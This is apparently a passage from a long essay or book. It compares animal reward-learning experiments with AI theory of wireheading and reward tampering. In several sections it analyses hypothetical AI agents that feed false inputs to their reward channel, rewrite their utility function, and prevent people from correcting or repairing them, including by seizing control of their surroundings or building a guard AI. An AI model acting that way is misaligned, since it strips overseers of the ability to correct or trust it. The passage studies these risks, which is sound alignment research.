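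Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, compared a red key on which pecks cancelled the grain with a white key on which pecks made no difference. They found that pigeons were sensitive to the difference, even though it did not stop them pecking. Williams and Williams had also tried lighting a second, harmless key alongside one that cancelled the grain. The birds moved their pecks to the harmless key, and soon switched keys when the experimenters swapped the two.

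Lesaint and colleagues explain all this by proposing that pigeons add together the outputs of two learning systems. A model-based system learns that pecking cancels the grain. A model-free system stores a value for each object, such as the key or the food tray, and pushes the bird toward the object with the highest value. In their simulations, a bird with a weight of 0.9 on the stored values keeps pecking and loses almost half its food, while a bird with a weight of 0.2 soon learns not to peck. They chose these weights by hand to reproduce the behaviour, so the simulations show that two such systems could produce it, but not that pigeons have them.

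Some real pigeons also behave like the second kind of simulated bird. A 2006 experiment by Sanabria and colleagues found little persistent pecking, about as much as remains when a light stops predicting food. In another experiment, seven of twelve pigeons never started pecking under the cancelling rule. Lesaint and colleagues suggest that, by chance, Williams and Williams had mostly sign-trackers and Sanabria had mostly goal-trackers. The two experiments also used different procedures, so this explanation remains a guess.

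In the original experiment, pecking the lit key turned off its light, so the pigeons were not pecking as part of a plan to obtain lit keys. They show that a learner can understand that an action loses it food and do it anyway, because an object has acquired a value that planning does not fully override. A robot with both kinds of learning could likewise be drawn to push a button in front of it without being inclined to cross town for one.

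Williams and Williams also found that birds pecked at a constantly lit key when it was alone, but ignored it once a key that lit up only before food was available. Lesaint and colleagues attribute this to the long stretches when the constant key was lit and nothing happened. The robot's blue walls lost value in the same way. A button fixed to the wall is in view all day, like the constant key, whereas a press happens only just before a reward. The press should therefore gain more value than the button.

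### A cue for disgusting salt

In both the pigeons and the robot, value is a stored number that changes only through experience. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether the pull of a cue also changes only through experience. They ran a thin tube into each rat's mouth. When one lever came out of the wall, a sugar solution flowed through the tube. When another came out, the rat got a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The rats learned to recoil from the salt lever.

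The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that drain the body of sodium and produce a craving for salt, a state these rats had never been in. At the next session, they presented the levers without any liquid. The rats jumped on the salt lever and gnawed it, although they had always found the salt solution disgusting and had not tasted it since receiving the drugs.

A rule that only stores a value for the lever can't produce this behaviour. If training had left the salt lever with a value of −1, that value would still be −1 when the rat next saw the lever, and would rise only after the rat had tasted salt and found it good. When the lever appeared, the rats' brains must have combined a learned link from the lever to salt with a new estimate of salt's value to a body short of sodium. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces this idea to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who proposed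 in the 1980s that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the animal's bodily state, as the taste of food depends on hunger.

Even though the rats gnawed the lever hard, its attraction thus depended on the value of the salt. This fits poorly with the sign-trackers that kept approaching a lever after their food had lost its value. A new need may increase a cue's attraction at once, while a fall in the reward's value takes longer to reduce it, but no experiment described here compares the two directly.

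Byrnes discussed the experiment in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020). He proposed that the learned part of the brain predicts the taste of salt, and that the innate part, which monitors sodium, responds to the prediction with reward before any salt arrives. If that is right, a brain's reward function can score things the animal only expects. The office robot's much cruder reward function cannot reappraise the press when circumstances change, so any reappraisal would have to come from the planner.

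Robinson and Berridge attribute the sudden attraction to the brain's dopamine circuits, partly because markers of nerve activity rose there. Dopamine may matter less to salt hunger itself. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change the appetite for salt, though that experiment measured how much animals consumed, not how they responded to a cue.

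### Switching dopamine neurons on with light

Recordings show when dopamine neurons fire. To find out what the firing does, experimenters add a gene for a light-sensitive protein to dopamine neurons and run an optical fibre to them. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) used this method to undo blocking, the effect that kept the robot's lamp from gaining value.

Experimenters first trained rats for two weeks to fetch sugar water from a port whenever a tone sounded. For four more days, a light came on with the tone, and the sugar stayed the same. Rats ordinarily learn little about the light, because they already expect the sugar. In nine rats, the experimenters used a laser to switch on dopamine neurons for one second each time the sugar arrived, when those neurons would normally have been quiet. Nine other rats received the same stimulation between trials, and ten received the laser but lacked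 the protein that responds to it.

The next day the light came on alone, with no sugar. On the first trial the nine stimulated rats spent more time at the port than either comparison group. The effect faded quickly, roughly as one would expect once the rats had seen that no sugar followed the light. Averaged over three trials, the difference between the groups fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.055). For the robot, an added error of 1 at the sixth reward, the first with the lamp lit, would raise the total error from 0.031 to 1.031 and the lamp's value from 0 to about 0.52 in a single step. A second experiment by the same team replaced the sugar with water and found that dopamine stimulation slowed the rats' loss of interest.

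*Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015), by two of the researchers involved, cites such work as support for a causal role of dopamine in learning. A control in the 2013 paper is at least as relevant to the button. Steinberg and colleagues gave rats two flavours of sugar water that they liked equally, and stimulated dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. The burst had raised the value of a cue that came before it, but the rats did not come to prefer the flavour it accompanied. If they had valued the burst itself, they should have preferred that flavour.

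The neuroscientist Weixing Pan reports that stimulating dopamine neurons at the time of reward was enough to start and maintain reward-seeking in animals. Stimulating them in place of a cue did not start it, and the animals did not use the burst to predict what was coming. A learner can attach value only to what it can perceive, so if animals cannot notice a dopamine burst as an event, they cannot come to value it. A lever then remains a better target for their desires than the signal that trains them.

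Animals will work for dopamine alone. Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, let mice press a lever that activated their own dopamine neurons. Every mouse took up pressing it. After weeks without the lever, the cues that had accompanied it prompted the mice to press again. When the experimenters then paired pressing with a mild foot shock, some mice gave up and others kept pressing.

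In the mice that kept pressing the lever despite shocks, the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps weigh options, was more excitable, and damping its activity reduced the compulsive pressing. In a 2018 follow-up by Pascoli and colleagues, about 60% of mice persisted. When the team strengthened the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum, an area involved in habits, mice that had given up began to press through the shocks. Weakening these connections in the persistent mice had the opposite effect.

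These laboratory mice had nearly the same genes and the same training, and the reward was as direct as experimenters can make it. Around four in ten still valued it less than avoiding a mild shock. The mice that stopped may well have still wanted the lever, but not enough to accept the shock. This matters for controlling a learner through its desire for a button, because the button must outweigh the other things the learner cares about.

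### Doubts about the prediction error

Work since 2020 has challenged the prediction-error account of dopamine. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) describes three experiments in which rats learned cues while experimenters triggered bursts of dopamine. The rats learned which event followed which, even when neither event had any value, but the cues did not gain value of their own. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025), a review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, includes this kind of learning among the functions of dopamine bursts. On this view, dopamine helps build the world model as well as the value function, so an animal may learn what a lever paired with a burst predicts without coming to want the lever.

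Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, dispute the error account more directly. In their theory, an animal that receives a reward looks back for events that precede rewards more often than chance would allow, and dopamine marks the events worth this search. They report that dopamine in mice fitted their theory where its predictions conflicted with those of the standard rule. In a debate that continues, Qian and colleagues (2025) replied that the standard rule can fit such results if the simulated learner represents the time between trials realistically.

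In a third approach, Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) tracked the face and body movements of mice from the first day of training. They found that each animal's early dopamine responses predicted how its behaviour developed, but not how strongly its brain came to respond to the cue. In their model, dopamine sets how fast the animal adjusts its actions, with no error signal and no need for a value function. This is the most serious challenge to Byrnes's picture, because a brain that learned only which actions to repeat would have no way to rate a plan such as taking the button home.

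None of these papers denies that cues become attractive. The findings on sign-trackers, pigeons and salt-starved rats are observations of behaviour, so they hold whichever theory of dopamine is correct. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* takes the sign-trackers as evidence against a pure prediction-error account, because both kinds of rat learned the same thing about the lever but only one kind showed the dopamine shift. The dispute does cast doubt on confident forecasts of where value will settle that rely on the learning rule alone. The worked numbers for the robot assume the standard rule, which an engineer can build in but the brain may use only in part.

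### When something else is on offer

How much a rat presses a lever when it has nothing else to do is a poor measure of how much it values the lever. Lenoir and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose between a lever that delivered cocaine intravenously and one that gave them water sweetened with calorie-free saccharin. Of these rats, 94% preferred the saccharin. Raising the cocaine dose did not reverse this preference, which also held in rats that had already escalated their cocaine use.

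The saccharin result probably understates the hold that an instant reward would have, though it seems to be evidence against the idea that an artificially strong reward crowds out all others. Cocaine raises dopamine far more than sweet water does, but intravenous cocaine takes tens of seconds to do so, while sweetness registers at once. Canchy and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacokinetics trumps pharmacodynamics during cocaine choice*, found that delaying the sweet drink as well turned the rats toward cocaine. Credit assignment favours whatever comes just before the reward, and a reward button has no such delay.

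In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models*, Venniro and colleagues (2018) let rats that had learned to give themselves methamphetamine or heroin choose between a lever that delivered the drug and one that opened a door to another rat. The rats chose the other rat regardless of sex, drug dose or length of abstinence, even when they scored high on a scale modelled on the psychiatric criteria for addiction. The preference weakened when the experimenters delayed access to the other rat or punished the rats for choosing it.

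In all these experiments, the alternative to the drug was something the animal's own reward function already favoured, since rats evolved to like sweetness and company. The office robot is rewarded only for the press. Any rival to the button would have to be something the robot had come to value through earlier training, or a step that leads to the press, such as a can in the bin. The animals' choices are therefore good evidence about a button added to a learner with many sources of reward, but much weaker evidence about a learner that has only the button.

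### What a few hits do

Byrnes's method for building a learner that wants its button pressed relies on a comparison with addictive drugs, where a few uses leave a person wanting more. Animal experiments support part of this comparison. Most pigeons first pecked a lit key within 40 pairings of the light with food. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* reports that, after 20 to 25 repetitions, monkeys came to prefer a picture followed by juice plus dopamine stimulation over one followed by juice alone.

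A handful of rewards can be enough to make a cue matter, provided they come far apart. In *Few-shot learning*, Burke and colleagues (2023) gave one group of mice a tenth as many cue-reward pairings as another group over the same total time. The mice learned as much from each widely spaced pairing as from ten closely spaced ones. In the spaced group, the dopamine response to the cue appeared after as few as four pairings and the behaviour after nine. The robot's rule depends only on the number of rewards, so it misses the effect of spacing.

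The human figures are for dependence, a more severe outcome in which the drug comes to dominate a person's life. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) used a national survey of Americans aged 15 to 54 to estimate the share of people who had ever used a drug and had at some point become dependent on it. The share was 32% for tobacco, 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine, 15% for alcohol and 9% for cannabis. Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated the risk over a lifetime of use at about 68% for nicotine, 23% for alcohol, 21% for cocaine and 9% for cannabis.

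These percentages cover everyone from people who tried a drug once to daily users of twenty years, so they don't give the odds of addiction after a few hits. They also don't measure wanting. Someone who smoked three cigarettes, enjoyed them and chose never to buy a packet may have wanted a fourth, but would still be counted among those who avoided addiction. People can also stay away from heroin because they know what it does, which rats can't. A robot that understood how the next press would change its desires might avoid it for the same reason, if it already cared about something the press would displace.

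A few strong, immediate rewards will very likely make a learner of this kind value whatever reliably comes just before them. It is less clear how much the learner will value that thing compared with everything else it wants, and the mice facing shocks suggest that this can differ between nearly identical learners. That variation is a nuisance in animals, but a software builder could use it by training many copies, testing each one, and keeping the copy that wants the button most. This would work only if the test can distinguish wanting to press the button from a habit of going where the button is.

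## From agents defined to maximize reward to learners that acquire desires, 2011 to 2022

The animals in the dopamine experiments had to learn what to want, but theorists writing about powerful AI around 2011 mostly left out that learning. They defined an agent as something that chooses whichever actions will bring it the most reward, then asked what it would do once it could interfere with that reward. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the AI researchers Ring and Orseau worked out an answer for a reward-seeking agent and three agents with other goals.

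### The delusion box

All four agents are versions of AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected utility across all of them. No real computer could run it, but theorists find it useful because it never misses a good plan, so its choices show what pursuing its goal leads to. The reward-seeking version has the simplest goal. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives, a number between 0 and 1, and it counts all rewards equally up to a fixed number of steps ahead.

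Ring and Orseau then gave the agent a delusion box, their term for any mechanism that lets it change its own inputs. Everything the world sends to the agent passes first through the box, which runs a program the agent writes. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. In the office, it might be a small device on the button's wire that the robot could set to send a 1 whether or not anyone had pressed the button.

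The agent sets the box to send 1 forever, once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from leaving the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step, because a working box pays the maximum every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, which generously supposes that a world without a box would pay the maximum for honest work. Comparing the two gives the condition for using the box:

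P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time P reaches two thirds, and one that expects 0.9 will use it by the time P reaches about 0.91. Either agent could start earlier, because the generous assumption favours leaving the box alone. Even if the agent understands exactly what its designers wanted, it will still use the box, because its utility depends only on the reward.

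According to *Delusion Box*, a short reference entry, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau's more surprising result is that the problem remains without a reward. One of their agents is designed to reach a goal defined by what it observes, so it programs the box to show it those observations sooner than real work could. Another is designed to predict its next input correctly, so it makes its inputs predictable. Only the agent designed to learn as much as possible about its environment avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from signals it wrote itself.

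Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the world can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code is either the original or a "simpleton" version that always sets the box to send 0. A reward-seeking agent that knows this receives 1 at every step as long as its code stays intact, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to protect its own code. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, but point out that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world. They present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments", a weaker claim than proof, and the survival result covers a special case. Still, it suggests that a robot that had captured its own reward might not be harmless, because it would have a reason to stop anyone from repairing it.

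Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls Ring and Orseau's delusion box a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rats, since in both cases an action raises the reward directly. The analogy is less exact than Hibbard claims, because the agent has a model of the box and chooses it for its predicted effect, whereas the rats had no concept of an electrode.

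### Judging the future with the present rule

Also in 2011, Dewey's *Learning What to Value* discussed the same problem and a way around it. The AI researcher Abram Demski later explained the idea by imagining that the rule for scoring outcomes sits in a box. An agent that learns to predict the box's output and plans to maximize it will alter or remove the box whenever doing so raises the output. A designer can instead build the box into the planner, which then uses the box to score each future it foresees and picks the one with the highest score. The planner uses the current box even to score futures in which it has tampered with the box.

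The office robot illustrates the difference. Its reward rule sends 1 each time the contact behind the button closes. Suppose the robot has three plans for the next 100 minutes, and the person will stop pressing the button if the robot stops clearing up.

| Plan | Reward the robot will receive | Score by its present rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bin rubbish while the person presses ten times | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button itself, once every two minutes | 50 | 50 |
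| Spend a minute rewriting the rule so that it sends 1 every minute | 99 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes the reward it will receive rewrites the rule. A robot with the present rule built into its planner predicts the same 99 ones from rewriting it, but scores that future by how often the contact closes, which is never, so it has no reason to rewrite the rule. However, it presses the button itself instead of clearing up the rubbish, because the present rule counts only contact closures. Judging futures by the present rule therefore preserves that rule along with any mistakes in it.

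Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, conclude that an agent's ability to rewrite itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees how the change will affect its later behaviour and judges the resulting future with its current utility function. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for making legal moves and winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

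If the agent judges the future with the function it will have by then, it rates typing the command above any game of chess. If it judges with its current function and foresees that its later self will no longer care about chess, it expects to lose games after typing the command, so it declines. An agent could also use its current function but wrongly assume that it will go on playing as well as before. It would then see no harm in typing the command, and might do so for no particular reason.

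In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard had already proved that an agent of this kind has a best policy in which it never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues strengthened the result by proving that, under their definitions, every best policy essentially avoids self-modification. Both results are about ideal planners that the designer has given a fixed utility function, and they don't establish that a learner trained with rewards will become such a planner.

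An ideal planner can feed its reward rule false information even if the rule itself is protected. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore treat tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Ring and Orseau's box is an example of input tampering. Suppose an engineer replaced the robot's button with a camera and a rule that counts cans on the floor. The robot could leave the rule alone and hold a photograph of a clean floor in front of the lens. If the built-in rule scores predicted camera images, that plan gets the highest score.

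Hibbard responded by defining utility on the agent's model of the world. The robot's score would then depend on how many cans it believes will be on the floor, and a photograph would not change that belief. Hibbard concedes that this works only as well as the model does. For example, if he mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

Judging with the present rule makes the robot leave its reward rule alone, but it can also make the robot stop others from correcting the rule. If someone discovers that the rule is badly chosen and wants to replace it, the robot will score the replacement by the old rule and may find it worse. Everitt and colleagues count preventing such an update as reward tampering too.

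### A planner and a simple updater

Both of Demski's designs require someone to decide in advance either that the agent will pursue the reward it receives or that its planner will contain a particular rule. A brain-like learner starts with neither. Its value function begins empty or random, and rewards gradually shape it until it can judge plans. Byrnes described how he thinks this works in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021).

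He begins with a planner that has no desires and adds a simple updater, which he calls a demon, that can edit them. The updater compares how strongly the planner desired a situation with the reward that followed. If the planner gave the situation 10 points and the reward turned out to be −5, the updater changes the desires to narrow the gap. It does not understand the world or what any of the desires mean, so it has to rely on a crude rule, such as lowering the appeal of whatever the planner is thinking about at that moment, which is also how the office robot learns.

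Byrnes's brain-like planner cannot apply the reward function to imagined cases. It learns how rewarding something is only when it happens, as when someone expects to be bored by a film the second time and enjoys it more. To evaluate plans, it relies on its value function, a learned estimate that may be badly wrong about new situations. In Demski's preferred design, the planner can apply the scoring rule to any imagined future and get the true score.

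In 2022 Byrnes placed a brain-like learner closer to Demski's agent with the built-in rule than to an agent that maximizes reward, because the learner too judges plans by its current standard. In the learner, however, the updater occasionally changes that standard to better match the reward function. Between changes, the learner's world model may predict that a plan will bring a great deal of reward while its value function gives the plan a low rating, and the learner acts on that rating.

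The planner and the updater together can look like a reward maximizer, since rewards keep shifting the planner's desires towards reward. On this view, the planner by itself pursues whatever it currently wants. As a commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out, the arguments about the delusion box still apply to planners built to maximize future reward. They apply to a brain-like learner only if the updater has made it want reward.

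Byrnes calls the arrangement awful. A planner that knows about the updater may not want its desires edited. He would not mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if the reward circuits in his brainstem made him stop loving his children. He likewise expects an AI planner to sabotage its updater by default, unless it has also learned to approve of the updater's work. Hibbard's proof concerned a different agent, but the motive is the same, because a planner is more likely to achieve its current aims if it keeps them.

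### Desires attach to concepts the learner has

The updater can only raise or lower the value of things the planner can think about. In Byrnes's example, a person can like football only because the brain has learned a concept of it. Someone might enjoy a pattern of sounds on first hearing it, but could not have wanted or planned to hear it beforehand. In the same way, a robot that knows nothing about its own software cannot want a high number in its reward register, however often that number has changed its behaviour. It first needs a concept of the register, and then the updater has to assign value to that concept.

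The planner rates thoughts, and one action can appear in several thoughts. A person may find "I'm going to the gym to get ripped" attractive but "I'm going to the gym" much less so, although both describe the same action. Similarly, the robot might rate a plan to overwrite its register differently depending on whether it thinks of the plan as collecting reward or as damaging its own software. Its desires may therefore be inconsistent, and predicting what it wants requires considering how it is likely to describe its options to itself.

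Byrnes also doubts that the brain keeps separate records of what it wants for its own sake and what it wants as a means. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket only to check Twitter. After enough repetition, he began reaching for it without knowing why. The updater had given value to the reaching itself. The robot could likewise come to want the press directly, even if it first treated the press as a sign of something else, at least until it found that rewards no longer followed.

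### Why credit may miss the reward signal

A robot that has read its own documentation would have a concept of its reward signal. Byrnes gave three reasons in 2021 why the updater might still give most of the credit to something else.

The first factor on his list is timing. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that come slightly before the reward, the reward signal arrives too late to receive much of it. The button press comes just before the signal, so it can receive far more.

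His own later discussion of timing weakens this argument. In 2022 he imagined walking down the street thinking about a television programme when somebody punches him in the back. If the updater worked instantly, he would come to associate the programme with back pain. He thinks the brain mostly avoids this by letting attention turn to the pain before it assigns credit. But attention may also have time to turn to a reward signal that the learner can notice, so that the signal is in mind when the brain assigns credit. The timing argument is strongest for a learner that cannot perceive its reward signal, as the rats apparently could not perceive bursts of dopamine.

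The brain can also link an outcome to something that happened much earlier. People and rats that become nauseous come to dislike what they tasted a few hours before. Byrnes cites research suggesting that neurons representing a taste stay in a special state for several hours after firing, so later nausea can still change how the taste is valued. An engineer could give the robot a similar mechanism, and how long the state lasted would affect whether the button press, the can in the bin or something from earlier that morning gained the most value.

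In what he calls "finders keepers," the first concept to predict a reward accurately tends to keep the credit. A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain pleasure. Years later the same person learns that certain brain signals predict it equally well, but the reward is no longer a surprise, so the updater has nothing to correct and the signals gain no appeal. This is blocking, the same effect that kept the office robot's lamp from gaining value when it lit together with a familiar press.

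The argument depends on the order of learning and on how well the older concept predicts reward. People learn about candy before neuroscience, but an engineer could build a robot that reads about reward functions before it receives its first reward. Its concept of the reward signal would then compete with the press from the start. The protection also fails when the older concept predicts poorly. If the person at the button is forgetful and presses for only half the cans, a can in the bin is a poor predictor of reward, and the robot would probably learn to predict reward from the press. If the wire behind the button were also faulty, the press would be unreliable too, and a robot that monitored its own reward register would find that the register always predicted reward correctly.

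Byrnes's remaining reason is that a learner may have built-in biases, or priors, about what kind of concept receives credit. Rats easily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before nausea, but they do not easily learn to freeze at a taste or feel sick at a sound. Perhaps the part of the brain that predicts nausea receives information about taste but little about sound. Byrnes suggested that some circuits may similarly favour simple sensory events over abstract ideas, though he said he was still confused about how this works. Such a bias would favour the visible button press over the reward signal, which is an invisible number. It would offer little protection if the engineers displayed the robot's current reward on a screen, because the reward signal would then also be a simple sensory event.

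None of the three reasons rules out the learner placing some value on the reward signal. Byrnes thinks they might reduce that value, but that eliminating it would require special methods, such as finding the concept of reward in the trained world model and fixing its value at neutral. He doesn't claim that anyone knows how to do this.

### Weak and strong wireheading drives

A learner with a weak wireheading drive wants more reward signal, other things being equal. Byrnes thinks that almost all people have something like this drive, if a wish to feel good is a rough equivalent, and that a brain-like AI will have it by default. He defined a strong drive in 2021 as one where reward is "the sum total of everything that I care about in the universe", and in 2022 as wanting a higher reward signal and being willing to do anything to get it.

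He claimed in 2022 that avoiding a strong drive is trivial and automatic, because the updater only has to have given value at least once to anything other than reward or feeling good. This is almost true by definition if a strong drive means caring about nothing else, since a learner that values a tidy floor even slightly cares about something else. But "at least once" is too weak a condition, because the updater can also take value away, as it does from the button press after someone cuts the wire. A tidy floor that gained value in the robot's first week might have almost none left by its tenth.

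The claim is much less reassuring if a strong drive for reward means being willing to do anything for it. Suppose the robot gives a tidy floor a value of 1 and a high reward signal a value of 100. It cares about tidiness and would rather have both, but it would sacrifice 99 tidy floors to keep the reward signal. Its drive for reward is still weak by this definition, because it would give up the signal for 101 tidy floors. Someone who shares an office with the robot would hardly notice the difference between this weak drive and a strong one.

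The electrode patient whom Portenoy and colleagues described was in roughly this position, as she still cared about the family she neglected. The mice that gave up their dopamine lever once it also brought shocks were not in this position, so a direct reward does not always override other desires. Both cases suggest that the strength of the drive matters more than whether a rival desire exists.

A very large reward could make the drive grow quickly. All the robot's rewards so far have been 1, so nothing it has learned to value in the office has a value much above 1. Suppose that, by accident or while exploring, it writes 1,000 into its reward register. It expected no reward from this, so the prediction error is 1,000, and at a learning rate of 0.5 the value of overwriting the register rises from 0 to 500 in one step. The robot keeps its other desires, but it now values overwriting several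 hundred times as much as any of them.

An engineer could limit the damage by having the updater treat any reward above 1 as 1. That would cap the size of each reward but not how often rewards come. A robot that wrote a 1 into the register every second would still collect far more reward than a person at a button could give it, and plans are worth more when they lead to more rewards. Brains have a natural ceiling because neurons can fire only so fast, which may partly explain why people with ordinary access to pleasures keep several interests. Whatever the ceiling, Byrnes's condition does not by itself stop reward from dominating. Whether it dominates depends on the relative sizes of the robot's desires, which depend on the rewards it has received.

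Byrnes also raised the possibility that a learner with a weak drive might modify itself into one with a strong drive. He thinks a wireheading AI could be dangerous, though he accepts that a brain-like learner could not think properly with its reward signal stuck at maximum, because the signal guides its thinking. Ring and Orseau's agent, by contrast, reasons perfectly well with its reward fixed at 1. But the brain-like learner makes its plans before it starts wireheading. If it realizes that people will repair it within the hour, it has a reason to look for a better plan, which might involve first taking control of its surroundings or building another AI to guard it.

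In 2021 he still thought it was a bad idea to control a robot by having a person hold a reward button, but he wrote that the robot "might or might not want to" grab the button.

### Reading about cocaine

Byrnes argues that a learner's world model can contain the fact that an action would bring an enormous reward without the learner wanting to take that action. His example is cocaine, which he has never taken. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet he feels almost nothing either way when he imagines taking it. His explanation is that the updater changes desires strongly after a first-hand experience of reward and barely at all after reports of one, so people become addicted to cocaine by using it rather than by reading papers on how it binds to dopamine transporters.

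For the robot, knowledge of the reward register is therefore less dangerous than experience of overwriting it. The robot might read in a manual that writing 1,000 into the register would produce the highest reward the software can represent. This would change its prediction about its reward, but reading does not close the contact behind the button or give the updater a surprising reward, so the robot's value function would stay the same.

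Hearsay can still affect what a learner does, however. A friend's praise is enough to send someone to a restaurant they have never tried, because they already value good meals. Similarly, a report that cocaine brings intense pleasure should make it at least slightly attractive to anyone who already values pleasure, which on Byrnes's account includes almost everyone. Everyone who has tried cocaine first chose to do so without knowing firsthand what it was like. Curiosity or the company of friends may explain many of those choices, but some people must have acted on what they had heard.

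So the cocaine example supports only the narrow claim that information about a reward does not create a desire for reward, but can direct one that already exists. A robot that gives no value to its reward signal will not be motivated by reading the manual. A robot that gives it a little value will learn from the manual where to get much more reward, and how strongly it responds will depend on whether its value function rates a thousand units of reward much more highly than one. Byrnes's muted reaction suggests that in people the rating does not rise in proportion to the reward, though this is one man's introspection, and he also knows that cocaine is dangerous.

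Desires can sometimes change without new experience. The salt-starved rats were drawn to the salt lever before they had tasted salt while short of it. But they had an innate sensor for sodium, and the office robot has nothing comparable.

Hibbard had used a similar example in 2013 but explained it differently. He wrote that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because his model of the world tells him that the drug would change his future motives. He would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife and others close to him, and since he values them now, he rates that future as bad. The thought of the drug therefore repels Hibbard, whereas it merely fails to attract Byrnes. A robot in Byrnes's position has no aversion to overwriting its register, so it might do so out of curiosity, and one try could be enough to create the desire. A robot in Hibbard's position would refuse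 the first try, but only if it foresaw the effect and already cared about something it would lose.

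## The 2022 argument that reward shapes a learner but is not its goal

Hibbard turns down methamphetamine because he foresees what it would do to the things he cares about. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) uses a similar refusal as one step in a longer argument against the idea that machines trained with reward will pursue it. Turner says he used to believe that trained agents try to get reward, even though he wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, and he partly blames textbooks for that belief.

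He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In his example, such an agent would rather have the reward of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza and get no reward. The definition depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without having any concept of reward.

Turner makes two claims about deep reinforcement learning, in which the learner is a large neural network. The first is that the trained agent will not value its reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". This still allows the agent to value it a little, or as a means to something else. The second is that reward does not measure how good an outcome is. Engineers often reward a learner for steps they don't care about in themselves, a practice called reward shaping. They might give the office robot a reward of 0.1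 for turning towards the bin because this builds a useful habit. Turner thinks designers should choose every reward this way, for its effect on the learner.

### Pizza, rubbish and the "cognition-updater"

Someone goes out for pizza with friends and takes a bite. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite: that the evening would be fun, that the pizza place was close, that you pay at the till. None of these thoughts is about reward, so the process doesn't strengthen a desire for reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would be strengthened too, and Turner accepts that this is a path to wireheading. Even then, the ordinary thoughts would get some of the credit.

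Turner suspects that the word "reward" misleads people, because in everyday English a reward is something one wants. He suggests "cognition-updater" instead, and uses that name for the button in his example, which someone presses when an AI puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the AI's network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens its ways of finding rubbish and putting it away. Later the AI learns what the button does and considers pressing it, foreseeing that a press would make it more likely to press again. Turner asks why it would want that, since no press has ever strengthened a thought about obtaining updates.

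He had in mind policy-gradient methods, a model-free family that includes REINFORCE and its descendant PPO, and their arithmetic supports him. Suppose the robot chooses between carrying a can to the bin and wandering off, and a single number, its tendency, sets the odds. In the simplest version of the method, after the robot carries a can:

new tendency = old tendency + learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of carrying)

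If the tendency starts at 0, the probability is 50%. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward of 1 raises the tendency to 0.25 and the probability to 56%, and a second reward of 1 raises the probability to 62%. The rule uses reward only to multiply the size of the change. The robot never estimates how much reward an action will bring, so nothing in this small learner could count as wanting reward.

A large network is more complicated, because it can compute things nobody put there. In the discussion under the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how the language model GPT-3 could have gone from tracking which words occur together to using what the words mean if training could only strengthen what a network already does. Turner agreed that training can build new abilities out of random noise. In November 2022 he corrected the essay, which had described reward as merely reinforcing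 the computations that came before it.

He still expects the new abilities to concern the task. A network that earns reward by leaving a maze has to distinguish exits from walls, because turning right earns reward only where the exit is on the right. It has no similar reason to compute the contents of a reward register. That seems correct, but the argument weakens when the register holds information the network could use to choose better, as it would for a robot whose employer keeps changing the job.

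Turner also anticipated the question of why a learner would not think early on that binning rubbish leads to reward, and then have that thought strengthened. He replied that one might as well ask why it would not think that binning rubbish leads to blue walls. In 2025 he withdrew part of this reply, because a language model has been trained on a lot of text about reward before anyone starts rewarding it, so it may well already have thoughts about reward that can be strengthened. He now says the question is empirical.

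### Proofs that assume a learner tries everything

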